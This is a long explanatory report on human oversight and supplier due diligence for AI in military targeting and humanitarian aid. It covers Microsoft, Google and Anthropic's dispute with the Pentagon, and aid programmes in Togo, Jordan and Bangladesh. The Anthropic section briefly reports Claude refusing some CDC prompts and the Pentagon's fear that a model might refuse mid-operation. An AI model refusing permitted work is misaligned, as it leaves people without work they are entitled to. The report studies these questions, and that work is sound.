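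The most practical approach is to match the review to the change. An update to the map display might need only a quick automated check. A retrained model would need the full set of test cases. A new type of target, source of data or region would need new tests, a legal review and a fresh human rights assessment. Changes the army makes itself, such as lowering the score at which the software nominates a building, would also need review.

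Small increases in error can still add up. Suppose the ministry accepts any update that raises the error rate by no more than half a percentage point over the previous version. A system that started with 2 per cent of its nominations wrong could pass ten checks in a row and end up with 7 per cent wrong. Testers therefore need to compare each update with the version the lawyers originally approved, as well as with the previous version.

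## What have technology companies done about military use of their products?

A supplier doing due diligence should find out how an army uses its product and act if that use harms people's rights. Microsoft's attempt to do this with the Israeli military is the most fully documented by a large company. Microsoft initially reported that it had found nothing wrong.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military

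In May 2025, after press reports and staff complaints, Microsoft (2025) confirmed that it supplied Israel's defence ministry with software, cloud services and AI tools such as translation. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It reported "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its Azure cloud platform or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken its terms of use.

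Those terms prohibit unlawful harm to people and require customers to put AI under human oversight. But Microsoft acknowledged that it can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers. It also can't see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support. Its investigators also agreed not to open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. With these limits, the review could easily have found no evidence even if the army had broken the terms.

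On 6 August, the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, the intelligence division whose officer had lectured on target scoring, was storing huge numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, and the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by one unit of the ministry.

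Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators still hadn't opened any of the ministry's files. They reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found support for parts of the Guardian's story, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft presumably had many of these records in May, but it lacked a precise allegation. Smith thanked the Guardian for information from sources the company could not reach.

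Staff had also pressed the company, and The New Arab reports that a dozen employees had been fired or arrested after protests over its work for Israel. The company acted after outsiders had done much of the monitoring, and its own review then confirmed some of their findings.

Microsoft's decision came 50 days after the article. Guardian reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre suggests that Unit 8200 moved the intercepted calls out of the Netherlands within days of publication and planned to store them on Amazon's cloud. The decision therefore probably affected where the unit stores its intercepts more than how many it collects. However, Microsoft publicly confirmed part of a story about a secret programme, which few suppliers have done.

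Smith said that Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups called on the company to suspend any other business that was contributing to abuses by the Israeli authorities. After the review, Microsoft announced tighter human rights controls, stricter checks on security customers worldwide and new channels for staff to report concerns, according to *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*, an article on the Israeli news site ynet (Adelson, 2026). The staff channels may prove the most useful, because unless Microsoft relaxes its privacy commitments, it will still depend on people to report what those commitments bar it from looking for.

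### Google and Project Nimbus

Google has moved towards military work. It was an early contractor on Project Maven, but withdrew in 2018 because employees objected. That year it published AI principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed those prohibitions. Senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.

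Google's new principles promise appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These commitments resemble what campaigners ask for, but it is harder to hold Google to them than to the old promise, which anyone could have tested by asking whether Google had sold AI for a weapon. Outsiders have no way to tell whether oversight inside an army is "appropriate".

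Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including the military. Google has said the contract isn't aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Google's lawyers and policy staff had warned, before the company signed, that Israel might use the services in connection with human rights violations. In May 2025 the Intercept reported that Google had also known how little it would be able to see or control how Israel used the services. Consultants had recommended withholding machine-learning tools from the Israeli military.

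If these reports are right, Google carried out the first step of due diligence reasonably well. It identified the risk while it could still refuse the contract or negotiate better terms, but signed anyway. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that the contract bars both companies from cutting off the Israeli government, even if the government breaks their normal terms of service. Under such a clause, Google could not lawfully do what Microsoft did.

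The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has asked Google and Amazon how they are keeping their human rights promises. EFF says that neither company has given a substantive answer and that Amazon did not acknowledge the request.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic's terms of use for the language model Claude. It had used a government version of Claude since March 2025, under a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

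Neither prohibition covers advice on targets abroad. An officer could use Claude to help draw up a list of strikes in Iran and spend 20 seconds approving each one without breaching either prohibition. The dispute matters for decision-support systems mainly because it tests whether a supplier can set any limits.

The most detailed account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

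Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

The government mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A contract that forbids something the law allows gives the supplier some power over policy, and voters can't remove the supplier's executives. The Pentagon also considered the restrictions unnecessary. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according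 to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

The Pentagon also feared that Claude might fail when troops needed it. Anthropic's training of each new version affects what the model refuses to do. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him that officials would have to call in real time to request an exception to a prohibition, which would work poorly during a battle.

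Michael also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael wrote that the episode made him seriously doubt whether the company would keep its software running.

Anthropic replied that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI changed what governments can do with data on their citizens. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use of Claude in that operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The company also said it had no means of interfering, because it can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model once it is running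 on the department's systems. Its usage policy is a contract that it can't enforce by technical means.

That evidence, which the government didn't rebut, refutes the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off during an operation. The concern about future versions is more serious, because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each one before use, but no test covers every situation in a war. However, this is true of any developer's model, and the government conceded in court that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" AI. The government's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since on 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

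### Two rulings on two statutes

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco on 27 August. The statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Nobody disputed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

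On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. As Bot Mutiny explains, the judges accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. They found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

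Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that the law was aimed at deceptive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk.

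Henderson's argument is stronger. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading of the law, the Pentagon's remaining suppliers also "manipulate" their products. The Pentagon could then legally choose which of them to treat as a threat.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since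 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November, so the designation remained in force.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI accepted "all lawful use", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested the deal contained further protections.

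*All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds little evidence that these protections restrict much. It argues that current laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. OpenAI's head of national security replied that the company meant the law as it stood on the day the contract was signed. According to the essay, the contract probably doesn't work that way. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer.

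The objection about changing rules is strong. Directive 3000.09, which contains the rule on human judgment, is only department policy. If officials waive it, a use it prevented can become available under an "all lawful use" contract without renegotiation, whereas Anthropic's prohibition would have stayed the same.

### What the law requires of suppliers

The European Union is the only major jurisdiction that has tried to make due diligence compulsory for large companies in every industry, through its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. The directive requires companies to identify harm to human rights and the environment, prevent or end it, and accept complaints. An amendment agreed in December 2025 cut back the directive before it had applied.

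The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. The amendment raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. Non-EU companies are covered if their turnover within the EU exceeds €1.5 billion. Microsoft and Google meet this threshold, but none of the start-ups that sell targeting software do. The amendment also removed the EU-wide rules on when victims can sue, leaving that to national law, and delayed compliance until July 2029.

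Even for the largest companies, the directive barely covers military use. It applies to a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", which includes suppliers and any partners that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf. It does not cover what customers do with those products. The directive also excludes the distribution, transport and storage of weapons and other export-controlled goods once a government has authorised the export.

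A German company that sells targeting software to a foreign army would therefore have to check its suppliers for forced labour, but wouldn't have to check whether the army's strikes kill civilians. The rules are less clear for cloud companies, because a lawyer could argue that hosting intercepted calls in a Dutch data centre is part of Microsoft's own operations, which the directive covers. The UN Guiding Principles do cover what customers do, but they aren't binding.

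Lawmakers left the downstream gap partly because export licensing is supposed to fill it. Under EU rules, governments must refuse to license military equipment if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use it in serious violations of humanitarian law. Exporters of surveillance technology must also tell the authorities if their due diligence shows that a buyer may intend to use an unlisted product for repression or serious abuses. The authorities can then require a licence.

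Drimmer points to the US Foreign Assistance Act, which prohibits the sale of defence articles to governments with a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations and restricts licences for crime-control equipment. Litigants have begun to test such rules, and Nicaragua has sued Germany at the International Court of Justice over its exports to Israel.

A big advantage of export licensing over a company's own due diligence is that the official who decides earns nothing from the sale. But licensing depends on a product crossing a border. Anthropic needed no export licence to supply its own government, and a foreign army that rents storage in a Dutch data centre may never receive an item that needs one. Officials also usually decide before the export, when they can't know how the army will use an update two years later. Most general-purpose cloud services and chatbots aren't on the control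 lists.

### When a supplier has leverage

In practice, a lot depends on whether the supplier can influence its customer. In these cases, the supplier needed to know about the misuse and have the right and the ability to respond.

| | What the supplier could see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Israeli defence ministry | Its own business records, but not the customer's files or servers | Disable services, as it did for one unit |
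| Google, Project Nimbus | Very little, according to the Intercept | Reportedly nothing, because the contract bars it from cutting off service |
| Anthropic, Pentagon | Not the prompts, and not how staff used the model | Invoke the contract or withhold new versions, but not switch off a deployed model |

A company that knows about a military use of its product and acts on it may still not stop that use if the customer can go elsewhere. When Google left Project Maven, Palantir took over the work. Unit 8200 had somewhere else to store the phone calls it had collected. Claude looks replaceable too. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other parts, many of which are older than any language model.

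Still, losing Claude mattered to the Pentagon. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities", gave the department six months to phase it out, and considered compelling Anthropic to supply it, which suggests that Claude was hard to replace. The Pentagon's dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, and that may be why Michael was still trading drafts with the company in March. But a government can respond by penalizing a domestic supplier in ways that an ordinary customer can't. Israel, for example, could stop buying from Microsoft, but it couldn't bar American military contractors from dealing with the company.

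Suppliers would have far more leverage if they all insisted on the same few limits, because the customer could not avoid those limits by switching suppliers. Some of their employees seem to want this. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their employers have an obvious commercial reason not to adopt shared limits, and agreeing on terms with competitors may also expose them to antitrust claims.

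A supplier acting alone has more influence over how its product works than over what the customer wants to do with it. An army will probably find another supplier if a company tells it not to bomb junior fighters in their homes. But it has little reason to switch if the company makes its software display the age of the intelligence behind each target, and that display helps reviewers every day.

### Who should set the limits

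Even someone who distrusts a particular government can argue that elected governments should set the limits. If companies set them, an army would fight under different rules written by different executives, and some of those rules might be bad. A supplier could refuse to support a defensive war its owners disliked, or drop a restriction when it needed the money, as Google dropped its own list. Soldiers' lives may also depend on software that someone outside the chain of command has restricted. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

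On the other hand, companies are ordinarily free to refuse to sell a product for a particular use, and the people most at risk from a military system usually live abroad and have no vote. Developers also know things about their systems that officials don't. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from understanding how Claude behaves and fails, not from second-guessing the Pentagon's operations.

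This last argument supports one of Anthropic's prohibitions much better than the other. Whether Claude is reliable enough to select and attack targets is largely a technical question, and a warning about it is like an aircraft maker's limit on how much a plane can carry. The Pentagon could test the claim and should want to hear it. But how much data the state may collect on its own citizens is a political question. Anthropic may well be right that the law is out of date, but updating it is Congress's job, and a contract with one vendor is a weak substitute because it no longer applies once that vendor is gone.

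Until Congress acts, a company that thinks a use is dangerous can decline to support it, and the government can buy from someone else. Both sides could accept that arrangement, and Amodei had offered to help with the handover. The appeals court's ruling puts the arrangement in doubt. The UN Guiding Principles call on suppliers to identify dangerous uses and try to prevent them, and a prohibition in the contract is one of the few ways to do that before the harm occurs. If such a prohibition can get an American company designated a national security risk, its lawyers will advise against asking for one.

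## What do oversight and due diligence require when AI is used in humanitarian aid?

Aid agencies buy language models and data platforms from some of the same companies that supply armies, and they usually have less money than armies do to check these products. A family that one agency turns down often has nowhere else to go. But someone wrongly refused aid can usually still report the mistake, whereas a family whose house an army has bombed may be dead.

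The latest figures on aid workers' use of AI come from a January 2026 survey, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026). Of the 1,729 respondents, 95 per cent had used AI for work and 75 per cent used it daily or weekly. Only 23 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy, while 16 per cent said it was developing one and 45 per cent said it had none. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the survey may have attracted AI enthusiasts and overstated use.

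Local organisations had the highest rate of daily AI use, but only 13 per cent of their respondents reported a policy on its use, against 31 per cent at international charities and 39 per cent at UN agencies. Most people used commercial chatbots to write, translate and summarise. Fewer than one in ten used AI for tasks such as forecasting or analysing satellite images. Ordinary office use can still do harm. A field worker who pastes a list of families into a free chatbot to translate it has sent their names to a company, and without a policy may not realise that this is a problem.

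Confidence in AI is growing faster than training. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the share of respondents who believed AI had led to better decisions rose by 16 percentage points to 54 per cent, while the share who had received training from their organisation rose by two points to 34 per cent. Nobody tested whether the decisions had improved. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", because agencies are turning to it while needs grow and budgets shrink. The same cuts leave fewer staff to check its output.

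### Choosing who receives cash

In 2020 Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to the rural poor during the pandemic, but it had no register of who was poor. The last census, from 2011, had no data on household wealth. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government choose recipients using satellite images and phone records.

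The government used wealth estimates based on satellite images to pick the 100 poorest cantons, the country's smallest administrative areas. Surveyors then phoned 8,915 people living there and asked about their households. The researchers trained a model to predict how poor each person was from records of their phone use, and applied it to other subscribers. The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of people in those cantons, so it paid the registered applicants whom the model ranked as poorest.

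Aiken and colleagues measured the *exclusion error*, the share of truly poor people whom a method wrongly leaves out. They compared the model with other methods the government could have used:

| Method | Share of the poorest 29% left out |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% |
| Everyone in the poorest type of occupation | 59% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
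| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% |
| Random choice | 70% |
| Informal workers, the programme's original rule | 78% |

The model missed more than half of the people it was meant to find, but it was still the best option available. According to GiveDirectly, the charity that worked with the government, 4,000 to 8,000 more people received aid because of the collaboration. The error figures are approximate because surveyors couldn't measure people's spending over the phone. The researchers instead defined "truly poor" using proxy questions whose answers explain about 48 per cent of the variation in spending, so some of the model's apparent mistakes may be errors in that measure of poverty.

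A good household survey would probably have identified the poorest people more accurately than phone records. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, phone records missed 50 per cent of the poorest and a perfectly calibrated survey missed 37 per cent, though real surveys become less accurate with age. GiveDirectly's *Five things we’ve learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) similarly reports that across Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, phone records were generally less accurate than in-person surveys, but more accurate than going by location or asking local leaders to nominate people. In Malawi, the charity enrolled 35 per cent of recipients through phone data and the rest in person, which halved the cost of enrolling each additional person compared with enrolling everyone in person.

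Officials in Togo chose the areas, the budget and the basis for ranking people, and the model's ranking then determined who received aid. The system was therefore closer to an automatic one than to decision support. Having an official approve each name wouldn't have helped much, because a reviewer has nothing to compare a phone-based poverty score with. Human oversight was more useful for the model as a whole. When the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent, which removed most of the advantage over choosing by area. Someone therefore has to check whether the model is out of date and pay for a new survey when it is.

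Many poor people also dropped out before the model was applied. About 40 per cent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 per cent of those succeeded, after an average of four attempts. Out of 100 eligible poor people, about 29 would have registered, and the model would have identified about 14 of them. This calculation is rough because the steps overlap, but even a perfect model would have identified only about 29.

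The same problem affects fairness. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, and that it did not put any ethnic group at a significant disadvantage. But they could test this only for people with phone records. In rural Togo, 33 per cent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of men. A programme that relies on phone data can therefore miss many women even if its model treats everyone in the data fairly.

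### Appeals by people who were left out

Jordan's Takaful programme pays poor families between 40 and 136 dinars a month (about $56 to $192). In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs it, first removes households that don't meet the basic eligibility rules. An algorithm then ranks the rest by 57 indicators, using data from an application form and 37 government agencies. Human Rights Watch examined the results in *Automated Neglect* (2023). It could not establish whether the algorithm uses AI, but the problems it found would arise either way.

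Some indicators can make poor people look better off than they are. A household that uses more electricity ranks as less needy, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. Owning an old car counts against a family even if they use it to fetch water. The algorithm counts only Jordanian members of a household, so it treats a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three foreign children as living alone. Applicants also told Human Rights Watch that the online form rejected them if their expenses exceeded their income. Ten said they had changed their figures to get through, so the algorithm ranked them on false information.

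The fund replied that it automatically excludes only families that own a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars, and that a quarter of recipients own cars. It said it accepts expenses up to about 20 per cent above income, a limit it introduced because many applicants had declared high expenses and no income. The World Bank, which finances the programme, called it one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" measures against poverty. Human Rights Watch's 70 interviews are enough to reveal faulty rules but not to measure how often the ranking is wrong.

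In Jordan, human oversight 
consists of staff visiting applicants at home or by video call, correcting the data, and running the ranking again. This works well for some errors, such as a false claim by an applicant with a flat to be living in a tent. However, staff mostly check whether the answers on the form are true, not whether the form asked the right questions. The visits can also introduce new biases. On one video call, an interviewer asked a couple to point the camera at "something messy" to show that they were really in need.

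An appeal by the excluded person can catch errors that a staff check misses. The applicant knows that the car in her records is 40 years old, or that she sold it last year, and she has a strong reason to speak up that an official reviewing many files lacks. Staff who check only the families on the payment list can find those wrongly included, but not those wrongly left out. In targeting, by contrast, the people at risk are the ones on the list, and they can't object before a strike.

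But in Jordan, a 2020 survey of applicants found that 75 per cent didn't know they could complain about the registration process. The fund still received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. Human Rights Watch calculated that each of the programme's 107 employees would have had to handle 934. That is about five per working day, which might be manageable if they had no other duties. If only a quarter of them worked on appeals, each would have about 25 minutes per case. The fund said it responds to 98 per cent of complaints, but a response can be of little use. One woman learned that her appeal had failed but wasn't told why.

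For appeals to work, the agency has to tell applicants why it rejected them and what data it used, in language they understand. The fund refused to publish its full list of indicators or their weights, so applicants had to guess. The person who hears the appeal needs the power to overrule the ranking, not just rerun it. The agency also has to reserve some money for successful appeals. Otherwise, once every place is taken, a successful appeal either achieves nothing or pushes out another family, which gives staff a reason to reject appeals.

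Even a good appeals system favours people who can read, own a phone and have time to complain. In Togo, appeals would have done little for the majority who never tried to register. An agency also needs to look for people the system has missed, for example by visiting a random sample of rejected households and asking local health workers who has no phone.

Human Rights Watch would prefer to avoid ranking people. It recommends universal benefits for groups such as children and old people, who would need to prove only their age or similar facts. By one estimate, a modest package in Jordan would cost under 1 per cent of GDP in its first year and slightly above 2 per cent by 2035. In a simulation for Togo, however, Aiken and colleagues found that a budget of $4 million did more good if it went to the people ranked as poorest than if it was divided among all 154,238 registered applicants, who would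 have received about $26 each. A government may be able to raise taxes to fund universal benefits, but an aid agency with a fixed grant usually has to choose between ranking people and giving each person less.

### Money released by a forecast

Aid normally arrives after officials have assessed the damage from a disaster and donors have responded. By then many families have sold their animals or borrowed at high interest to buy food. With forecast-triggered aid, also called anticipatory action, the agencies, donors and government agree beforehand which forecast will release funds and how much.

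In Bangladesh in 2020, the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund used a two-stage trigger for floods on the Jamuna river. The first stage released money for agencies to prepare if a forecast, roughly ten days ahead, showed that a severe flood was more likely than not. The second stage started the distribution, based on the Bangladeshi government's own five-day water-level forecast. The first stage was reached on 4 July, and the fund released $5.2 million. The World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, sent 4,500 taka, about $53, to more than 23,000 households by mobile phone.

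*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill, Dercon and Brunckhorst, 2021) compared families who received the money with similar families who didn't. Recipients were 36 per cent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood, and were still eating better three months later.

The forecasts came from conventional models of rivers and weather, but machine learning could supply them instead. Either way, nobody decides at the last moment whether to believe the forecast. People still exercise oversight, but they do it earlier, when they have time to argue about the decision. An official who has to approve $5 million before any rain has fallen has good reasons to wait. If the flood doesn't come, the donors will see that the official wasted money, whereas if the official waits and the flood does come, most people will blame the flood. Waiting another three days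 for a better forecast seems sensible each time, but it would defeat the purpose of the scheme.

Errors are also easier to tolerate here. If aid is triggered when a well-calibrated forecast gives at least a 50 per cent chance of flooding, up to half of the alarms will be false, but a false alarm means that poor families receive $53 they didn't need for a flood. Missing a flood is worse, and a trigger based on the water level at one point on a river won't detect flooding elsewhere. Local officials or residents are likely to notice that flooding before the forecasters do. A sensible rule would let people add aid when the trigger misses a flood, but not withhold it when the trigger is met.

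Experts still need to review the trigger between seasons. A new forecasting model may give a probability of 60 per cent in conditions where the old one gave 45 per cent, so an agency that replaces the model but keeps the threshold has changed its policy without deciding to. The trigger determines only when to pay, so someone still has to choose the recipients, with the difficulties found in Togo and Jordan.

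### Chatbots for displaced people

The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a refugee aid organisation, has run Signpost, an information service for displaced people, since 2015. In 2024 it was testing chatbots in El Salvador, Kenya, Greece and Italy that answered in 11 languages, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Taipei Times, 2024). A wrong answer could send a sick person to a clinic that has closed, or make someone miss the deadline for an asylum claim. Users would struggle to notice the mistake because they asked about something they didn't know, so checks by staff matter more here than in the cash programmes.

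The International Rescue Committee reports that in early pilots the answers met its quality standards about 75 per cent of the time and staff productivity rose by nearly 70 per cent. It concluded that a person had to review answers before they were sent. It gives no sample size and doesn't break the results down by language. If the figures are roughly right, a worker who used to spend ten minutes on a reply now spends about six, and one draft in four needs correcting. If staff caught nine out of ten bad drafts, 25 bad answers in every 1,000 would still reach users.

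It's also unclear how many of those answers were factually wrong. Signpost AI, the team behind the chatbot, describes four measures of quality: whether an answer is sensitive to trauma, is tailored to the person, avoids harm, and is honest about what the service can do. The team considered adding accuracy but decided the four measures partly covered it. If staff used only these measures in the pilots, a kind and clearly written reply with the wrong address might have passed.

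Protection officers, who deal with threats to people's safety, did notice a problem that an automatic check could easily have missed. The chatbot used "directive language", meaning that it told users what to do. A chatbot that tells a woman to report her husband to the police may put her in danger if the local police send her home. The team added its fourth measure to track such language.

The IRC now wants its systems to detect when they reach their limits and to answer users directly only when they have proved reliable. It has piloted them in eight countries, sometimes in direct contact with users. *International Rescue Committee (IRC)*, a profile by the non-profit data.org, reports that the project has served 9,202 people and that the system was working 99 per cent of the time. Neither figure measures whether the answers were right. Reliability in one language is also weak evidence of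 reliability in another, so the IRC would need to test each language and subject separately. For example, it might let the software give a clinic's opening hours in Spanish long before letting it explain asylum law in Pashto.

The Refugee Solidarity Network (2024) built a prototype chatbot with legal information for asylum-seekers in Turkey. Its main concerns include privacy, informed consent, wrong answers and uneven performance between groups. Reviewing a chatbot's replies does not protect the information people reveal in their questions. For example, a man who asks how to apply for asylum without his government finding out has given the agency, and perhaps its software supplier, information that could hurt him before anyone reviews the reply.

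### Due diligence on aid data: the Rohingya

In 2024 the UN Secretary-General issued guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology. It asks UN agencies to carry out the due diligence on their own systems that the UN has long asked of companies. The Secretary-General's plan for digital cooperation had asked the UN human rights office to write the guidance, according to the Internet Governance Forum (2023). It is meant for every UN body, according to *Human rights due diligence* by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. A UN (2023) draft included a checklist and a section on how agencies can become involved in harm. Because the document is only guidance, agencies have to turn it into rules of their own. UNHCR was still working on a formal due diligence policy in 2023, although it already had policies on privacy, data protection and procurement, according to Digital Watch's *Technology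 and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023).

UNHCR's work with the Rohingya shows why such an assessment has to come early. In 2017 Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. From 2018, UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government jointly registered the refugees, took their photographs and thumbprints, and gave them a card they needed to get aid. Bangladesh then passed details of at least 830,000 people to Myanmar so that Myanmar could decide whom to allow back.

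Human Rights Watch revealed this in June 2021 after interviewing 24 refugees. Nearly all said staff had told them to register for aid and had not mentioned sharing anything with Myanmar. Afterwards they received a receipt in English with a box ticked to show they had agreed, but few could read it. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said staff had asked each family separately for permission to share the data and had explained that refusing wouldn't affect their aid.

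Even if UNHCR's account is right, this kind of consent is weak. The ICRC's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action*, first published in 2017 and now in its third edition, warns that people in an emergency often can't consent freely, because they depend on the organisation that is asking. Where consent isn't valid, the handbook tells agencies to find another legal basis, such as protecting someone's vital interests. It also says they should collect no more data than they need, use it only for purposes compatible with the original one, and assess the risks before sharing it.

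Sharing the whole list seems unlikely to have passed these tests. Giving out aid and screening people for return are different purposes, and the recipient was the state the refugees had fled. UNHCR can fairly say that Myanmar needs some information before it can readmit anyone, but the agencies could have waited until a family asked to go home and then sent only that family's details. Human Rights Watch reported that UNHCR had carried out several risk assessments but no full data protection impact assessment.

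The risk also grew after the data was handed over. In February 2021 the army that had expelled the Rohingya seized power in Myanmar and gained control of whatever data the previous government had received. None of this required AI, but face recognition and record-matching software make an old list of names and photographs much more useful to whoever holds it, so agencies now have to consider future technology as well as future governments.

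Good rules don't remove the risk of theft either. In January 2022 the ICRC, which publishes the handbook, disclosed that hackers had broken into servers with data on more than 515,000 people, including missing people and their families. The most reliable protection is to avoid collecting the data, or to delete it as soon as it has served its purpose.

### The World Food Programme and Palantir

In February 2019 the World Food Programme (WFP) announced a partnership with Palantir, which Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN’s World Food Programme are partnering* reported was worth $45 million. At the time, WFP fed about 90 million people a year and bought three million tonnes of food. The agency said in *Palantir and WFP partner to help transform global humanitarian delivery* that at this scale even small efficiency improvements could save a lot of money. Privacy International warned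 that such systems put individuals and whole populations at risk. *The WFP and Palantir controversy should be a wake-up call*, by the humanitarian data specialists Raymond and Walker, described a "firestorm of criticism".

WFP replied that Palantir would have no access to information that identified individual recipients, and could not mine the data for its own purposes or pass it on. If WFP has kept to this, the arrangement is much safer than sharing the Rohingya list was, because nobody can look up a named person.

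Data without names can still endanger people. Suppose an agency's records show that it delivers 2,000 rations a month to a village in a war zone, then only 1,200 in May. Anyone with access to the records can infer that about 800 people have left. If the village belongs mostly to one ethnic group, they also know where that group lives and which way to look for those who left. An army could use the same figures to avoid killing civilians or to find them. WFP's reply dealt with individuals and mostly did not address this risk to groups.

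The partnership has since grown. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* relays a 2026 report by the campaign group Tech for Bad, which says Palantir's platform is now reportedly "the cornerstone of the WFP data ecosystem". The platform holds data on suppliers, transporters and partner organisations, and aggregate data on recipients.

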